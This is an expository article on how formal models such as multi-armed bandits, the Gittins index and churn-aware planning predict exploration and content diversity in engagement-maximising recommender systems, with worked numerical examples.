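# Exploration and content diversity in engagement-maximising recommender systems: what formal models predict

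## Engagement, exploration and how diversity is measured

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large catalogue to show each user, such as videos in a feed, songs in a playlist or films on a streaming homepage. Commercial platforms commonly tune these systems to raise engagement, meaning some behaviour they can measure, such as clicks, likes, plays or watch time. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Netflix, for example, defines engagement as the overall volume of consumption. Engagement is distinct from utility, the economists' term for how much users value what they consume. Platforms usually cannot observe utility.

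Each time someone opens the app, the system has to divide the screen between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means showing categories (topics or genres) that past behaviour suggests this person likes. Exploration means showing something whose appeal to this person is uncertain, partly to find out whether they like it. Exploration can lose a click today but make up for it over the following weeks.

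Since about 2010, critics have worried that personalised feeds confine people to a few topics. This worry conflates two possible causes. Feeds might be narrow because a system maximises engagement as well as possible, or because it does so badly, with crude predictions and too little exploration. Researchers can use formal models to separate the two by working out the best possible strategy for maximising engagement and then examining what it shows people.

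### The recommendation loop

The system's beliefs about a user are probabilities over the tastes that user might have. It recommends an item, observes the response, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and recommends again. Suppose a user has never seen a cooking video. If the system initially treats every click rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its expected click rate for cooking is one half. A click on the first video raises that estimate to two thirds, and a skip lowers it to one third.

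The system learns only about what it shows. If it stops showing cooking videos after a single skip, its estimate of the chance that the user will click on one stays at one third, even if the user would have clicked on most later cooking videos.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes any such cycle with two functions. An update function combines the system's current internal state, its last action and the resulting observation into a new state, and a policy maps that state to the next action. For a recommender, the state is the set of beliefs, and the policy is the rule for choosing what to recommend given everything observed so far.

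Many recommenders use relevance scores rather than explicit probabilities, and retrain at intervals rather than after every click. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a system using records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. At each choice, a simulated user picks from the recommender's top 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses without the recommender. At the end of every simulated month, the recommender retrains on the accumulated choices, including those it influenced.

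### The multi-armed bandit

The basic model of the choice between exploring and exploiting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler's choice among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the standard version, in which an algorithm has K arms and T rounds. In each round, it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, which is fixed but unknown to the algorithm. It observes only the reward from the arm it picks. Applied to one person's feed, each category is an arm, each recommendation is a round, and the reward is engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 for a skip.

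The simplest policy is the myopic, or greedy, policy, which picks whatever has the highest expected reward in the next round only. Suppose the system knows for certain that a user clicks on football 60% of the time, and it has never shown them cooking but expects a 50% click rate. The myopic policy shows football. Showing football reveals nothing about cooking, so the policy keeps showing football in every later round.

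Another policy shows cooking once, stays with it after a click and returns to football after a skip. The trial lowers expected clicks by 0.1 in the first round. There is a one-half chance that the user clicks, which raises the estimate for cooking to two thirds and makes every later round worth about 0.067 clicks more than football would have been. If the user skips, the policy loses nothing further. On average, the trial adds about 0.033 clicks to each later round, so it raises the expected total if the user stays for more than three later rounds.

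Whether those later rounds carry enough weight depends on the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that weights the next round's reward relative to the present one. All later rounds together weigh δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one. That ratio exceeds 3 when δ is above 0.75, so a platform with a δ above that should try cooking. (A policy that could drop cooking after a few skips would make the trial worthwhile at a somewhat lower δ.) *Why wait?* (2026) describes exploration as an investment, in which the platform accepts an immediate expected loss in return for information that improves later choices. It also notes that the discount factor is commonly read as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. On that reading, δ = 0.75 describes a user who stays for four rounds on average.

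The optimal policy maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. The reward here is engagement, so the optimal policy may not be good for the user. It is sometimes the same as the myopic policy, and *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) reviews early work that identified conditions under which this happens.

Looking one step further ahead than the myopic policy is not always enough either. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which a player opens boxes and may keep only one prize. The player already has a prize worth 10, and opening either of the two remaining boxes costs 1. The first box holds 14 with probability one half, the second holds 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise they are empty. A player who can open only one more box should choose the first. But a player who can open both should start with the second, for an expected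 total of 11.4 against 11.3, because the first box is still available if the second is empty. The order in which a system tries uncertain options therefore matters, as well as how many it tries.

Much of the bandit literature uses a different yardstick, regret. Slivkins defines it as the expected reward from always playing the best arm, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the algorithm actually chose:

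R(T) = T·μ_best − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)]

If the user's true click rate is 80% for cooking and 60% for football, a policy that shows only football for 100 rounds has a regret of 20 clicks. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the greedy strategy fails to keep regret low, while algorithms that explore deliberately can keep it to the order of √(KT) for K options over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. A policy can do well on regret and poorly on discounted reward, or the reverse, because regret weights every round equally while discounted reward gives later rounds less weight.

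### Diversity within one feed

Individual diversity is how varied one person's recommendations or consumption are. The crudest measure counts categories. It ignores proportions, and for that reason many studies use Shannon entropy instead:

H = −Σ s_c ln s_c

where s_c is the share of category c. Entropy is 0 when everything comes from one category, and with n categories it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all have equal shares.

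A feed of ten items with two from each of five categories has shares of 0.2 and an entropy of ln 5, about 1.61. A feed of ten with eight items from one category and one from each of two others has an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1), about 0.64. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common categories, which is 5 for the first feed and about 1.9 for the second. Simply counting categories gives 5 and 3, which misses much of the difference.

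A diversity score computed over categories depends on how those categories are defined. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) computes entropy over the 13 podcast categories that Spotify used at the time, one of which was "News & Politics". A listener who played only political podcasts, but from every side, would score zero. Measures based on distance avoid fixed categories. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the most widely used one, intra-list diversity, as the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in a recommendation list. Its value depends on how one represents the items and measures the distance between them. What a feed offers can also be more varied than what the user consumes, if the user skips most of it.

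### Diversity across the catalogue

Aggregate diversity is how evenly consumption spreads over the catalogue across all users. Two common measures are computed from each item's or category's share of consumption. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, and runs from 1/N when all N shares are equal to 1 when one item accounts for all consumption. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of shares, divided by 2N. It is 0 when shares are equal and approaches 1 under extreme inequality. Higher values of either measure mean less diversity. The two can give different results because the Herfindahl index squares the shares, which gives most of the weight to the largest ones. In the model of Netflix viewing in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a switch to recommending only the most popular titles raises the Herfindahl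 index by 42.5% but leaves the Gini coefficient almost unchanged.

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. For example, a service with two users and four categories might show both users the same feed at first and then personalise it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First user's ten items | 5 news, 5 comedy | 8 news, 2 sport |
| Second user's ten items | 5 news, 5 comedy | 8 comedy, 2 music |
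| Entropy of each feed | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Herfindahl index, feeds pooled | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Gini coefficient, feeds pooled | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each feed has narrowed, but consumption across the catalogue has become more even. When all users see the same number of items, the entropy of the pooled feeds equals the average entropy of the individual feeds plus a term for how much the feeds differ. Here each feed's entropy falls by 0.19 and the differences between feeds add 0.69, so pooled entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.19.

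In a study of Spotify users who streamed at least one podcast, Holtz and colleagues found that average entropy within a user's streams was 11.51% lower with personalised recommendations than with a list of podcasts popular in the user's demographic group, while diversity across users was 5.96% higher. They also illustrate the reverse with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender moves all four users to A and B, each person consumes two items instead of one, but the group consumes only two instead of four. Evidence about sales or viewing across a whole catalogue therefore cannot show whether any one person's feed has narrowed.

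Whether diversity appears to rise or fall also depends on the comparison. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, users with higher adoption rates mostly finished two simulated years with more even consumption than users with lower rates, most clearly in the Last.fm data. Yet at any fixed adoption rate, consumption became less even over time. They attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but they report it at every rate they simulated, including zero, where users ignore the recommender. Some of the decline presumably comes from how the simulated users choose on their own, since 40% of the items these users consider are ones they have consumed most often.

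Their measure also makes the result harder to interpret, because it is a Gini coefficient over only the items the user has already consumed and captures evenness rather than breadth. Someone who has played two artists five times each scores 0, the most diverse possible score. Playing a third artist once raises the coefficient to 0.24, which looks like a loss of diversity, while entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.93.

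### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separate two effects that people tend to merge in public debate. They define an echo chamber as a rise or fall in a user's interest in an item or category, caused by repeated exposure to it. They use "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content to show.

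Every recommender selects limited content, however, so the second definition must be narrower to identify a problem. The condition that matters over time is restricted exposure, a lasting state in which a user no longer sees some available categories, including some they might prefer. A filter bubble is restricted exposure caused by the system's selection. The user whose feed drops cooking for good after one skip is in a filter bubble, even though their tastes haven't changed. A user who sees football every day and grows steadily keener on it, while every other category still appears in the feed, is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble.

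Eli Pariser, the activist who coined "filter bubble", used the term in his 2011 book of that name for a personal information environment that keeps out opposing views, isolates people intellectually and damages public debate. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, point out that Pariser gave no definitive framework and that there is still no universally accepted operational definition. They define it as the variation between users' average genre tastes, inferred from what they consume, divided by the average variation within each user's consumption. This ratio can rise because users' tastes have diverged, even if no user's own range has narrowed, so a rise does not by itself show that exposure has become more restricted.

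### Assumptions of the basic model

The basic bandit model rests on four simplifying assumptions about the user. The user's tastes are fixed, so each category has the same chance of a click in every round, whatever the system has already shown. The user never leaves, or leaves at a constant rate that the feed cannot affect. Clicks measure value, so a policy that maximises engagement also maximises utility. Finally, the user does not get bored, so the tenth cooking video in a row is as likely to get a click as the first.

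## Why a platform that learns optimally stops showing new topics

Under the myopic policy, the platform never shows a user cooking content, so it never learns whether they like it. A patient platform does better by experimenting. But even when all four assumptions of the basic model hold, its optimal policy is to experiment for a while and then settle on one option for good, and with some probability that option is not the one the user likes best.

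Economists first proved this about pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller picks from a finite set of prices and maximises expected discounted profit over an infinite horizon. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe Rothschild's question as whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to end up with complete information about demand. He showed that, in general, the seller is not. Prices in his model are like categories in a feed because the seller learns what a price earns only by charging it.

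The result can also hold when the seller can charge any price in a range. Harrison and colleagues describe a 1984 model by the economist Andrew McLennan in which the seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The curves cross at one price, where a sale is equally likely under both, so the seller learns nothing by charging it. In Harrison and colleagues' own example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and both equal 0.5 at a price of 1. McLennan showed that prices can converge to such a point even under the optimal policy. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that under general conditions a learner's beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth. Whether complete learning is optimal depends on the problem.

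In a feed, a topic whose appeal the platform already knows acts like the uninformative price.

### A worked example

Suppose a familiar topic pleases a user with probability 0.6, and the platform knows this. A new topic pleases the user with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the platform considers the two equally likely. The discount factor δ is 0.9. Users like every item that pleases them and dislike every item that doesn't, so engagement (likes) and utility coincide.

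The new topic has an expected like rate of 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the myopic policy never tries it.

The optimal policy depends on the platform's estimate of the probability that the user prefers the new topic. Each like multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each dislike divides them by 4, so the estimate depends only on the number of likes minus the number of dislikes. It starts at 0.5 and is 0.8 when likes are one ahead, 0.2 when dislikes are one ahead, and 1/17 when dislikes are two ahead.

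Showing the familiar topic forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.0 discounted likes. One alternative is to show the new topic once, keep it forever after a like and return to the familiar topic after a dislike. After a like, the expected like rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is worth 6.8 over all later rounds. The plan is therefore worth

0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 6.0) = 6.26.

A cleverer plan may do better still, so trying the new topic is worth at least 6.26, and the platform should try it.

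If the user dislikes the first item, the belief falls to 0.2. Working out the most a second trial could bring shows that it is not worthwhile. No policy can do better than a platform that already knew the user's taste, which would get 8 discounted likes from a user who prefers the new topic and 6 from one who doesn't.

- **Two dislikes ahead (belief 1/17).** The next trial brings 0.235 likes on average. Even if it also revealed the user's taste with certainty, the total would be at most 0.235 + 0.9 × (8 × 1/17 + 6 × 16/17) = 5.74. The platform should stop, for a value of 6.0.
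- **Level (belief 0.5).** A like takes the belief to 0.8, where full knowledge would be worth 7.6. A dislike takes it to 0.2, where one more trial that revealed everything would be worth 6.08. The value is at most 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 7.6 + 0.5 × 6.08) = 6.66.
- **One dislike ahead (belief 0.2).** A like, with probability 0.32, takes the belief back to 0.5, and a dislike takes it to 1/17. Trying is worth at most 0.32 + 0.9 × (0.32 × 6.66 + 0.68 × 6.0) = 5.91.

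Since 5.91 is less than 6.0, the platform should stop. (The exact values of trying the new topic are 6.49 at a belief of 0.5 and 5.86 at a belief of 0.2.) The optimal policy therefore shows the topic until dislikes outnumber likes by one and then drops it permanently, even if that happens after the first item.

A quarter of the users who would prefer the new topic lose it permanently, four-fifths of them after the first item. Two people with identical tastes can therefore end up with permanently different feeds because one of them happened to dislike one video. A user loses the topic if their count of likes minus dislikes ever falls one below where it started. For a user who prefers the topic, each item raises the count with probability 0.8 and lowers it with probability 0.2. Let r be the probability that the count ever falls one below its start. Either the user dislikes the first item, or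 they like it and the count then has to fall by one twice, so r = 0.2 + 0.8r². The solutions are 0.25 and 1, and 0.25 is the right one because the count drifts upwards. This is the gambler's-ruin formula, 0.2/0.8.

A more patient platform gives the topic more chances. If it waits until dislikes outnumber likes by two, the share falls to (1/4)² = 1/16. The same calculation at other discount factors gives the following:

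| Discount factor | Average rounds, if δ is the chance of another round | Dislikes ahead when the platform stops | Share of users who prefer the new topic but lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.66 | Under 3 | Never tries it | 100% |
| 0.66 to 0.938 | 3 to 16 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.938 to 0.986 | 16 to 70 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 0.986 to 0.996 | 70 to 280 | 3 | 1.6% |

The share becomes tiny as δ approaches 1, though it never reaches zero while δ is below 1. At δ = 0.9999, the platform stops once dislikes outnumber likes by six, and it loses one such user in 4,096. So the result is a serious limit on exploration only if the platform is fairly impatient or the tastes are hard to tell apart. The tastes in this example are easy to tell apart, but if the new topic pleased the user with probability 0.65 or 0.35 instead, a platform with δ = 0.9 would never try it.

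### The Gittins index

With several uncertain topics, working through every combination of beliefs quickly becomes impractical, because n topics with m possible states of belief each have mⁿ combinations. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) explains that the statistician John Gittins and his colleague David Jones broke this problem into n separate ones. The solution, which Gittins developed in a 1979 paper, computes one number for each topic from the beliefs about that topic alone. The optimal policy always shows the topic with the highest number.

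That number is the Gittins index. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives it as

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + δr₁ + … + δ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)]

where r_t is the reward in round t and τ is the round in which the platform drops the topic. The platform can choose any rule for dropping it, provided that the rule uses only what it has observed so far and shows the topic at least once. The top of the fraction is the expected discounted number of likes up to that point, and the bottom is the expected discounted number of rounds. The index is thus the best average like rate the platform can get from a topic that it is free to drop. Equivalently, it is the like rate at which a perfectly known topic would be just as attractive to show next.

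Uncertainty about a topic is valuable because the platform can keep the topic if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. If the platform considers every like rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected rate is 0.5 but the index at δ = 0.9 is 0.70. Weber also compares two drugs whose indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156. The doctor should try the first drug next. Its estimated success rate is lower, but its index is higher because there is less evidence about it.

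In the worked example, the indices are as follows.

| Likes minus dislikes | Belief that the user prefers the new topic | Expected like rate | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The familiar topic's index is always 0.60, because the platform knows its like rate. The policy shows the topic with the higher index, so it shows the new topic when that topic's index is 0.70 and drops it when the index is 0.54.

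Weber points out that the switch is permanent because the platform learns nothing about the new topic while it shows the familiar one. If switching was optimal in one round, staying is therefore optimal in the next. The 2020 paper *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* extends this argument to any rule that decides only from current beliefs. Once such a rule has picked an option with a known, fixed reward, it never returns to an uncertain one. A rule that sometimes picks at random can return to the uncertain option, but its random picks lose likes that the optimal policy would have kept.

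Suppose the catalogue holds 100 new topics, each as promising as the one in the example. An untried topic has an index of 0.70, so the platform moves on to one whenever dislikes of the current topic are one ahead of likes. (This assumes that it stays with the current topic when two indices tie.) Each topic has a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 of being one the user prefers and never being dropped, so the platform tries 1/0.375, or about 2.7, topics on average before it settles on one permanently. The user almost certainly ends up with a topic that pleases them 80% of the time. They never see about 97 of the others, about half of which would have pleased them just as often.

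### The incomplete-learning theorem

In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, Brezzi and Lai (2000) extend Rothschild's result to a general class of bandit problems. They assume that the options are independent, that past experiments do not affect the rewards an option produces, and that the learner's beliefs about an option change only when the learner uses it. The learner discounts future rewards and follows the Gittins index. Under these assumptions, the learner eventually uses only one option forever, and with positive probability a different option is better.

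An earlier theorem by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram helps to explain why. As Berry and colleagues report it in *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms*, whenever an optimal discounted policy selects an option, there is a positive probability that it will select that option forever. The policy can therefore keep selecting an inferior option that happens to start well.

Whether a platform that learns optimally stops showing new topics depends heavily on how it discounts future rewards. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) contrasts two traditions of research on bandits. Followers of the statistician Herbert Robbins give finding the better option priority over the rewards lost along the way. Followers of Gittins balance learning against collecting rewards, and the discount factor determines that balance. An algorithm in the Robbins tradition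 keeps returning to neglected options, though less and less often, and so eventually identifies the best one.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, model each category as an arm for each user, and observe that standard bandit algorithms eventually learn a user's best category and then show only that. So the feed narrows to one category whether or not learning is complete, although if it is incomplete, that category may be the wrong one. In a model with fixed tastes and no boredom, the platform varies the feed only to find the user's favourite category, and has no reason to continue afterwards.

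### Who loses when exploration stops

If 500 of 1,000 users like the one in the worked example prefer the new topic, the optimal policy drops it for 125 of those 500 and for all of the other 500. Of the 625 users left with the familiar topic, 20% would have preferred the new one, which is the probability the platform assigned to that preference when it stopped showing the new topic. The platform can't tell which users these are, and finding out would lose more likes than it would gain.

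Stopping is therefore right on average, and it doesn't harm users in expectation. Likes equal utility in this example, so the average user gets 6.49 discounted units of utility under the optimal policy, compared with 6.0 under the myopic policy and 7.0 if the platform knew everyone's tastes from the start. The 125 unlucky users lose out in hindsight, but each of them would have chosen the same policy before the first recommendation. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) builds on the same idea and studies algorithms that aim for good rather than perfect performance when time matters. With an unlimited supply of options, finding the best one may be impossible.

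This result does not depend on a gap between engagement and utility, though that gap matters a great deal for the balance between popular and niche content. A platform that cared only about its users would stop exploring at the same point, as long as it was as patient as they are. But platforms and users may well differ in patience. A user with a discount factor of 0.95 would want the platform to keep exploring after the first dislike, while a platform with a discount factor of 0.9 would stop. The platform would then explore too little for that user, even though its beliefs are correct and its measurements perfect.

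### Changing tastes, new items and related topics

The platform drops a topic permanently only if its belief about the user's taste stays fixed while the topic is out of the feed. Chakravorty and Mahajan list this among the features that make the Gittins index optimal, along with using one option at a time and rewards that depend only on the option in use. Real tastes change, which gives the platform a reason to try the topic again. Suppose that in every round there is a 1% chance that a user's taste for the new topic flips from 0.8 to 0.2 or back. After the platform drops the topic at a belief of 0.2, the belief drifts back towards 0.5 and reaches 0.39 after 50 rounds. At some point another trial becomes worthwhile. The user therefore loses the topic temporarily, for a period that depends on how fast tastes change.

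However, change brings a topic back only if it makes the topic look more promising over time. Fryer and Harms study bandits whose rewards can change even while an option is not in use, as in job search and occupational choice. They find that, under a condition on the direction of those changes, the optimal strategy is still a stopping rule with an index like Gittins's.

New items also restart exploration, but only if the system treats them as new options. A new podcast format has a high index because its appeal is uncertain. A new cooking video is scored using the system's existing estimate for cooking, so if the system has stopped showing cooking, adding more cooking videos won't bring the topic back.

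Evidence can also come from other topics. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, consider options whose average rewards all depend on a single unknown number Z:

average reward of option i = η_i + u_i·Z

where the learner knows η_i and u_i. If no u_i is zero, every choice reveals something about Z, and therefore about every other option. Both the greedy and the optimal policy then settle on the best option with probability one. In a feed, Z might be how much a user enjoys practical advice, so that their response to gardening videos predicts their response to cooking.

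But this result no longer holds if even one option has u_i = 0. Showing that option reveals nothing about Z, so a policy that chooses it once will choose it forever. Mersereau and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed uncertainty, both policies can then settle on this option even though another is better, provided that the uninformative option is the most attractive one for some values of Z. The familiar topic in the worked example is an option of this kind. The outcome therefore depends on whether the topics already in a user's feed are informative about the missing ones. A user's interest in gardening probably helps predict their interest in cooking, but it may reveal very little about their interest in opera.

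### Free exploration from varied users

A platform can use what it learns from one user to choose content for another. Suppose that one group of users likes football 60% of the time and a second group only 30%, and that the system predicts both will like cooking 50% of the time. Even a myopic system shows cooking to the second group, because it predicts they will prefer it. If they like cooking much more often than predicted, the system may raise its estimate for the first group too and start showing them cooking. The system can therefore discover new topics for some users without showing anyone a topic it predicts they will like less than the alternative.

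Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, work out when this is enough. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a list of features X for each new user before choosing an option. In their model, option i gives an average reward of X·β_i, where the weights β_i are unknown but the same for all users. The greedy algorithm estimates these weights from past data and shows each user the option with the highest estimated reward.

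The crucial condition is covariate diversity. It requires some λ₀ above zero such that, for every direction u,

λ_min( E[ X·Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

where 1{X·u ≥ 0} equals 1 for users on one side of a dividing line set by u and 0 for the rest, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. With two options, the system's current estimates always draw such a line, and users on either side see different options. The condition guarantees that both sides contain users, and that the users on each side are varied enough to reveal the effect of every feature. However wrong the estimates are, then, both options keep getting informative trials.

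Under this condition and some standard ones, Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options the greedy algorithm's regret grows only in proportion to log T, the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens the case by comparing algorithms on the same problem and showing that greedy almost matches the best possible rate whenever the paper's diversity conditions hold. Bastani and colleagues also cite some empirical support from Alberto Bietti and others, who tested greedy against a wide range of bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets and found that it beat them on more than 400. Those datasets came from fields such as medicine and sensors, though, and did not track one person's feed over time.

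Without covariate diversity, or with more than two options, Bastani and colleagues guarantee only that the greedy algorithm succeeds with some probability. Their Greedy-First algorithm starts out greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving fast enough, and begins deliberate exploration only if they are not. In *Greedy Algorithms for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show that, for problems with finitely many possible reward patterns, the greedy algorithm succeeds in the long run if and only if the problem has a property they call partial identifiability. Roughly, this means that the reward from a wrong choice is enough to show that the choice is wrong. The worked example lacks this property, because a like rate of 0.6 for the familiar topic is compatible with either taste for the new one.

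Covariate diversity also fails if a topic looks worse than the alternative for every user, because the platform then shows it to nobody. It fails for a single user whose features never change, because that user always falls on the same side of the decision boundary.

More basically, the platform can learn from other users only what people with the same features have in common. Suppose half the users with a given set of features like the new topic 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Data from a million of them would average 50%, and the platform's belief about the next one would still be 0.5. So the belief at the start of the worked example could already reflect perfect data about everyone else.

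Better features help, but they may not reduce the share of users who lose a topic they would prefer. Suppose the platform finds a feature that predicts a user's taste correctly 80% of the time, which makes it exactly as informative as one trial of the new topic. The platform no longer needs that first trial. But among users who would prefer the topic, the platform now never shows it to the 20% whose taste the feature predicts wrongly. It also drops the topic for 1/16 of the remaining 80%, which is another 5%. The total is still 25%, and most of those users never saw the topic.

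## How the risk of losing users to departure or rivals changes exploration

In the basic model, a platform loses one like when it makes a bad recommendation, but in practice it may lose the user, who can close the app or open a rival's. In the formal models, this risk can make platforms either more cautious about uncertain topics or more willing to take a chance on them.

### A session that ends at the first dislike

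*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a platform whose users each belong to one of several types. The platform knows how common each type is and the probability P(k, m) that a user of type m likes an item from category k. It does not know the current user's type, perhaps because privacy rules stop it from tracking individuals. In each round it recommends one category. It earns 1 for each like, and the user leaves at the first dislike. The platform maximises the expected number of likes, which is also the model's measure of utility, so engagement and utility coincide.

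Let b(m) be the probability the platform assigns to type m. The chance that the user likes an item from category k is then

p_k(b) = Σ_m b(m)·P(k, m)

and after a like, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(m) = b(m)·P(k, m) / p_k(b).

The highest number of likes the platform can expect, V(b), satisfies

V(b) = max over k of p_k(b)·[1 + V(b′)].

In the Rec-APC model, the probability that the session continues serves as the discount factor, and the platform influences this probability through its choice of category.

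A dislike is informative too, but the platform can't use the information because the user has left. Every remaining user has liked everything so far, so only one history is possible in each round, and the platform's policy is a list of categories. All users get the same list, and their tastes determine only how far down it they get.

### A gamble on enthusiasts

Keinan and Ben-Porat give an example with two equally common types and two categories, which could be opera and pop.

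| | Opera fans | Pop fans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of liking an opera item | 95% | 10% |
| Chance of liking a pop item | 79% | 81% |

A new user likes pop with probability 0.80 and opera with probability 0.525, so the myopic policy shows pop. A like hardly changes these probabilities, so the policy never switches to opera. A user who likes each item with probability p gives an average of p/(1 − p) likes before leaving. Under this policy, an opera fan gives 3.76 likes on average and a pop fan gives 4.26, for an overall average of 4.01.

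The optimal policy always shows opera. An opera fan then gives 0.95/0.05 = 19 likes and a pop fan 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, for an average of 9.56. This policy is optimal because likes per user, p/(1 − p), rise more and more steeply as the like rate p approaches 1. Moving an opera fan from a 79% like rate to 95% multiplies their likes by five, which outweighs the loss of nearly all the pop fans. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the optimal policy can outperform the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

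Both policies only ever show everyone a single category, so every feed has zero entropy, but they serve different users. Under the optimal policy, 90% of pop fans leave after one item and 99% leave within two. The optimal policy more than doubles the average number of likes, but half the users lose almost everything the myopic policy would have given them.

The platform would not see this in its own statistics. The like rate rises from 53% for the first item to 87% for the second and 94% for the third, but only because the pop fans have left, and no user's feed has improved.

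### Why the optimal policy settles on one category

Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the optimal policy eventually settles on one category and repeats it for ever, provided that all the like probabilities in the table are different and none equals 1. Their revised version, *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), assumes somewhat less. It requires that, for some g > 0, any two types' like probabilities for the same category differ by at least g, each type's like probability for its favourite category exceeds that for its second favourite by at least g, and no like probability exceeds 1 − g. Some such condition is necessary because, if all categories were equally good for everyone, the platform could alternate between them for ever and still be following an optimal policy.

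The proof rests on the fact that V keeps rising while the platform is unsure of the user's type. Call a belief unconcentrated if every type has a probability below 1 − ε. From such a belief, a like for the optimal recommendation raises V by at least

ε(1 − ε)g² / (1 − g).

The increase comes from belief shifting towards types that like the category more. If the platform showed the same category again, the chance of a like would be higher than before by the variance of the types' like rates divided by their mean. That variance can't be close to zero while the belief is spread over types whose like rates differ by at least g.

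But V can't exceed (1 − g)/g, since no user likes any item with a probability above 1 − g. It can therefore rise by the minimum amount only a limited number of times, so the belief is unconcentrated in only finitely many rounds. In all other rounds the platform is nearly certain of one type and does best to show that type's favourite, because showing another category would give up a sizeable chance of a like for very little information. The belief also can't move from near-certainty about one type to near-certainty about another without first becoming unconcentrated, so the number of such changes is limited too.

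The theorem alone is of little use for predicting real sessions, because with g = 0.1 its bound allows about 325,000 unconcentrated rounds, while no user would give more than 9 likes on average. Keinan and Ben-Porat therefore simulated randomly generated problems with ten categories and averaged 500 runs for each number of types. Average uncertainty about the user's type shrank roughly exponentially, with an R² of at least 0.98 for the fitted curves. The optimal policy showed one category from the start in some runs, and in others began with a safe category and later switched to a riskier one.

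A late switch affects few people. In one of their examples with three user types, the optimal policy shows a single category until about the fourteenth round. Their like-probabilities imply that only about one user in twenty remains by then.

The platform also does not necessarily converge on the user's true type. Suppose that easy-going users like category A 80% of the time and category B 70% of the time, while fussy users like A 50% of the time and B 60% of the time. Every like is evidence that the user is easy-going, whichever category the platform shows, so the platform ends up showing A even if it starts out almost sure that the user is fussy. A fussy user who happens to stay is then shown the category they like less, even though the platform has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

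### When the platform must also learn what each type likes

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, study an earlier model in which the platform doesn't know the click probabilities and has to learn them from a stream of users. They begin with users who all share the same tastes. After skipping an item, a user leaves with a probability Λ that depends on the category. The best policy always shows the one category with the highest value of

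P / [Λ(1 − P)]

where P is the chance of a click. This need not be the most popular category. Suppose users click on 80% of sports articles but leave after half of those they skip, and click on 60% of economics articles but leave after only a tenth of those they skip. Sports brings in 8 clicks per user and economics 15.

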